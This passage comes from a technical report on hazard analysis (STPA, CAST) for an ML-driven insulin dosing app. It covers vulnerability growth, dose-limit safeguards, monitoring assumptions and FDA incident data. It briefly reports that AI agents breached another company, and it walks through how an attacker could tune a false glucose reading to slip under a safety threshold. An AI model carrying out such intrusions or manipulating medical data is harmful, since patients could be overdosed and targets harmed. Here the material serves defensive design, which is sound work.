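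"Susceptible" here means that someone has published an attack on a similar model and that something the device connects to has a known flaw. The researchers did not try to alter the data going into the 11 products. For an attack to work on a real device, the flaw must exist in the version the patient uses and give the attacker control of the right data. The model must then respond as the published one did, and the rest of the system must pass the error on to the patient. Some of the 11 products would probably not meet all of these conditions.

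The count could also be too low. Elnawawy and colleagues found no flaw in d-Nav's compatible sensors, but d-Nav is among the 11 counted later because Mitra and colleagues included flaws in Android. One Drop is not among them, although the same group's tool found a published attack on the radio link of a similar glucose system. The figure of 11 out of 15 is a good reason to test these devices, but a hospital can't use it to determine how many of its own are vulnerable.

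### Flaws that people discover later

Even a perfect inventory of parts helps only against flaws that someone has already found. The number of public CVE records more than doubled in 2026.

| Period | CVE records | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48,150 | CVE.ICU |
| January to August 2026 | 57,883 | Zero Day Clock |
| 1 January to 14 November 2026 | 97,664 | CVE.ICU |

The first and last figures come from Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, and the middle one comes from Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard. If the two sources' counts are comparable, people published about 240 records a day up to August and about 540 a day after that. Cornelißen also reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. In June, researchers had expected about 66,000 for the whole year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs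 toward 66,000*.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. But part of the rise is because some organisations have been adding old flaws to the list, and more organisations may now issue CVE numbers. The danger to patients has therefore not necessarily doubled.

Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck says the share has held steady at about 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 of this year's records. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* gives VulnCheck's figure for that year as 422, or 1%. Zero Day Clock advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number of recorded ones, because changes in who can file a record affect only the second number. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams consider evidence of exploitation, their own equipment's exposure and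 the effect on their organisation, as well as severity scores.

That advice is sensible for deciding what to patch first, but it doesn't justify dismissing a flaw in an insulin system. The 1.4% covers only flaws that attackers have been caught using, and attackers who hit many targets are the easiest to catch. A person who wants to hurt one patient might use, just once, a flaw that no criminal group has bothered with. Ready-made methods also exist for a larger share of flaws than attackers have been caught using. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Health-ISAC, a health-care security organisation, that found 993 flaws in medical products, of which 160, or 16%, had publicly available exploits.

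Manufacturers also have less time to react to new flaws. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future puts the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw at 72 hours in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). A manufacturer that searches for new flaws every three months could be almost 90 days behind. Old flaws stay dangerous too. In the first week of September 2026, sensors that monitor for attacks recorded attempts to exploit flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019.

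Patching quickly is not enough. Of the 36 relevant flaws that Hallajiyan and colleagues confirmed in their test of SAMD, 14 had no patch, and three of those were rated severe or critical. A company can prepare for unpatched flaws with safeguards that don't depend on knowing the flaw, such as a limit on total insulin that is built into the pump.

### Patients, models and attackers change

A safeguard can stop working even if nobody finds a new flaw. Suppose analysts limit the insulin system to 0.6 units over several hours without a confirming finger-prick test. One unit lowers the patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, so a false reading can take them from 100 to 70 at worst. A year later the patient exercises more and one unit lowers their glucose by 75, so the same 0.6 units can take them from 100 to 55.

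Elnawawy and colleagues propose a risk profile for each patient that changes over time, since a patient is more vulnerable at some hours than at others. A simpler first step is to give the dose limit an expiry date, after which a clinician has to review it.

The model changes as well, and retraining can let in poisoned data. Even retraining on clean data could produce a model that gives more weight to the latest reading. That model might forecast more accurately but respond more strongly to a single false value. The company therefore needs to repeat its attack tests on each version, along with its accuracy tests.

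Attackers can learn a safeguard's rule and choose false readings that don't trigger it. Suppose a version of the app has only one safeguard, which is to ask for a finger-prick test before any dose above one unit. If an attacker sends a false reading of 180, the model recommends 1.2 units, so the app asks for the test and the attack fails. An attacker who knows the rule sends 165 instead. The model recommends (165 − 120) ÷ 50 = 0.9 units, the app doesn't ask for a test, and the patient's glucose falls from 100 to 55.

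The company should therefore judge a safeguard by the worst false data that can pass it. In this example, the threshold would have to be 0.6 units, counted over several hours, to keep the patient's glucose at 70. This threshold would require more finger-prick tests, but it would protect against attackers the analysts did not foresee as well as the one they tested.

The effort an attack requires can also fall after analysts have rated it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous agents had breached another company, Hugging Face. According to Carrier Management, the breach took hours, while a human would probably have needed weeks. Analysts who rated an attack as difficult because it would take weeks of expert work should revisit that rating.

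### Can early analysis find "unknown unknowns"?

Leveson and Thomas claim that engineers using STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development that were previously found only in operation. Their best evidence comes from comparisons in which analysts studied a system without being told that it had already had an accident. In some of these, only the analysts using STPA found the cause. An accident is a fairer test than a count of scenarios because the analysts did not choose the right answer. But the handbook does not report how many such comparisons were made, so readers can't tell how often analysts using STPA also missed the cause.

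The claim is convincing for dangerous interactions between parts that already exist or that engineers can imagine. An analyst who asked when it would be harmful to disable a rental car could have thought of ferries. For the insulin system, an analyst can write "the reading is believable but false" years before anyone discovers the flaw that makes such a reading possible. Nobody could have named that flaw at the design stage, or known which meters would contain it. Early analysis can thus cover an attack's effect before its cause is known, and the design of a dose limit depends on the effect.

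Even the list of effects depends on people thinking of the right circumstances. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge this in a later chapter, where their causes of accidents include hazards that analysts missed because the process was inadequate or they carried it out badly. They also describe a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, for the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS. It was the most complete fault tree Leveson had seen in 35 years of safety engineering, but they report that STPA would still have found many scenarios it lacked. A later method could presumably find scenarios that an STPA analysis lacks.

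No method can prove that its list of scenarios is complete. The four types of unsafe control action don't supply the circumstances or the causes, and a solver's proof covers only the conditions that someone wrote down.

Two teams working separately can at least estimate how many scenarios they have missed. Suppose one finds 30 scenarios, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all scenarios, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. The teams have 36 between them, so about four are missing. The true number missing is likely to be higher, because some scenarios are hard for everyone to think of.

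### Knowing when to reopen the analysis

Every design rests on assumptions, and Leveson and Thomas recommend writing them down and watching for leading indicators, their term for signs that an assumption is failing. The TCAS designers, for example, assumed that air traffic might reach 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile by 1990 and would not exceed that for 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depended on this figure, so someone had to keep checking it.

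The handbook distinguishes actions that keep an assumption true from those that prepare for its failure. In the insulin system, authenticating readings helps keep them genuine, and the dose limit protects the patient if they aren't. Engineers also choose "signposts", events that require a fresh check. The table applies the idea to the insulin system.

| Assumption | Sign that it may have failed | What to analyse again |
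|---|---|---|
| Patients use meters the company has examined | The app connects to an unfamiliar model | The false values that meter could send |
| One unit lowers this patient's glucose by no more than 50 | Records show larger falls | The dose limit |
| Nobody can alter readings between meter and phone | Someone publishes a flaw in the link, or the two devices hold different values | Every scenario that relies on the link |
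| Patients do finger-prick tests when asked | The app's records show skipped tests | Doses that depend on those tests |
| An attack takes weeks of expert work | Someone releases a tool that automates it | Ratings of how easy each attack is |

Warnings only help if someone acts on them, so a device company needs to give someone the authority to reopen a finished analysis and, if necessary, stop the product from giving doses automatically. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers decided in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. Its composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. The engineers designing a new plant still assumed it was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too.

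To watch for new flaws, the company needs an inventory of the system's parts. The software bill of materials that US law requires covers the manufacturer's own device, so the company should add the meters, pumps and phone software that patients use, which the app could record with their permission. Staff or software can then compare the inventory with each day's new CVE records. Recently there have been about 540 new records a day. If one in 1,000 concerned a part in the insulin system, the company would have about four a week to review, which even a small company could manage.

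Finding those four has become harder. MeriTalk reports that since 15 April 2026, NIST has added severity scores and product details only to the CVE records it considers priorities. It labels the rest "Not Scheduled". ThaiCERT's *NIST Adjusts Vulnerability Database Policy to Focus on High-Risk Threats* (2026) attributes the change to a 263% surge in reported flaws. A program that matches product names against NIST's data could miss a flaw in an unusual glucose meter because nobody has filled in the product field. The company should also subscribe to its suppliers' own security notices.

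Hallajiyan and colleagues suggest running SAMD again after release, and Mitra and colleagues plan tools that would reassess a device whenever a relevant flaw appears. Both would reduce the work of updating the analysis, but they would not detect a change in a patient's insulin sensitivity, so the company also needs to watch for the other warning signs.

### Working back from an accident with CAST

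If a patient is hurt, or nearly hurt, investigators can use Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST). It is based on the same accident model as STPA, but the analyst starts from a harmful dose that has already happened instead of asking how one could happen.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) sets out the method. Investigators establish the events just before the loss, define the hazard and draw the control structure as it was at the time. They examine the physical process first, then work upwards through the people and organisations that controlled it. The book also covers communication failures, a system's gradual drift towards higher risk, and hindsight bias, the tendency to judge past decisions by facts that emerged only later.

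Suppose a patient goes to hospital after the insulin system gives 1.2 units that they did not need. The phone's record shows a glucose reading of 180. In a CAST investigation, investigators would also read the meter's own memory and find that it had measured 100. The error therefore arose after the measurement, so replacing the meter, as a quick investigation might recommend, would not help. The investigators would then ask why the app accepted the value, why the patient had no independent warning, and why the company approved a meter that could not authenticate its readings. They might find that support staff had closed three similar complaints as sensor faults.

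The company would then return to its STPA and ask why this scenario was missing, or why the safeguard against it failed. Leveson and Thomas recommend a complete review of the safety process whenever a hazard occurs, even if nobody is hurt. For the insulin system, one confirmed dose to a patient who did not need it would be enough to trigger that review.

A single incident may be unusual, so Mitra and colleagues also describe a way to analyze many together. Software matches each part of an incident report to a control loop, identifies the safety constraint that failed, and counts the causes that recur. The group has applied this method to more than 10,000 reports on surgical robots from a 14-year period. It has since tried using language models to extract the causes, with analysts checking the results.

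### What incident reports reveal about attacks

Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse events in FDA data for devices with machine learning between 2015 and 2024. About 92% involved malfunctions and 7.8% involved injuries. About 61% of the reported problems concerned false negatives or poor or inaccurate inputs and readings.

| Reported problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Poor-quality image | 421 |
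| Not available | 295 |
| False negative result | 103 |
| High readings | 73 |
| Incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result or readings | 45 |
| Computer software problem | 42 |

Reports of high readings are about ten times as common as reports of low readings, which appear seven times. In a system that gives insulin, high readings lead to an overdose. But several of these reports concern one product, the Dario glucose system, and may reflect a fault in it. The counts are also not rates, because they don't show how many people used each device or how many problems went unreported.

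The reports are most useful to an analyst as evidence of where data goes wrong in practice. For example, one recall of the BodyGuardian heart monitor involved phone software whose pairing with the monitors had not been validated, so the monitoring centre might have received inaccurate data. The recall affected only eight units, but an attacker could deliberately cause the same problem by impersonating a patient's monitor.

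The reports are much less informative about whether anyone has carried out such an attack. A patient who sees a glucose value that disagrees with a finger-prick test will probably report a faulty sensor. None of the most common categories in the data is for tampering, and few patients or clinics could identify it. A successful attack may also leave no sign if the patient recovers and blames a skipped meal.

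The two security recalls of insulin pumps, one of which affected more than 90,000 users, are more direct evidence of a vulnerability attackers could exploit. The stated reason for both was the possibility of an attack rather than an actual attack. The danger also did not depend on a learned model, since an attacker could change insulin delivery directly.

This research found no confirmed attack on a patient through false glucose data. Elnawawy and colleagues knew of none in 2024, and Mitra and colleagues identified none in the recalls and adverse events they examined a year later. But attackers do sometimes cause physical harm through other control systems, as in the 2024 attack on heating in Ukraine.

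How reassuring the absence of confirmed attacks is depends on how likely an attack is to be recognised. If victims suspected and reported tampering in 10% of attacks, and investigators could prove it in 20% of those cases, 2% of attacks would be confirmed. A thousand attacks would then have produced about 20 confirmed cases, so attacks on that scale are unlikely to have happened. If there had been five attacks, the chance of even one confirmed case would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or just under 10%. The 10% and 20% are guesses, but a manufacturer could raise the chance of proving an attack by designing meters and pumps to keep their own protected records, which investigators could compare with those on the phone.
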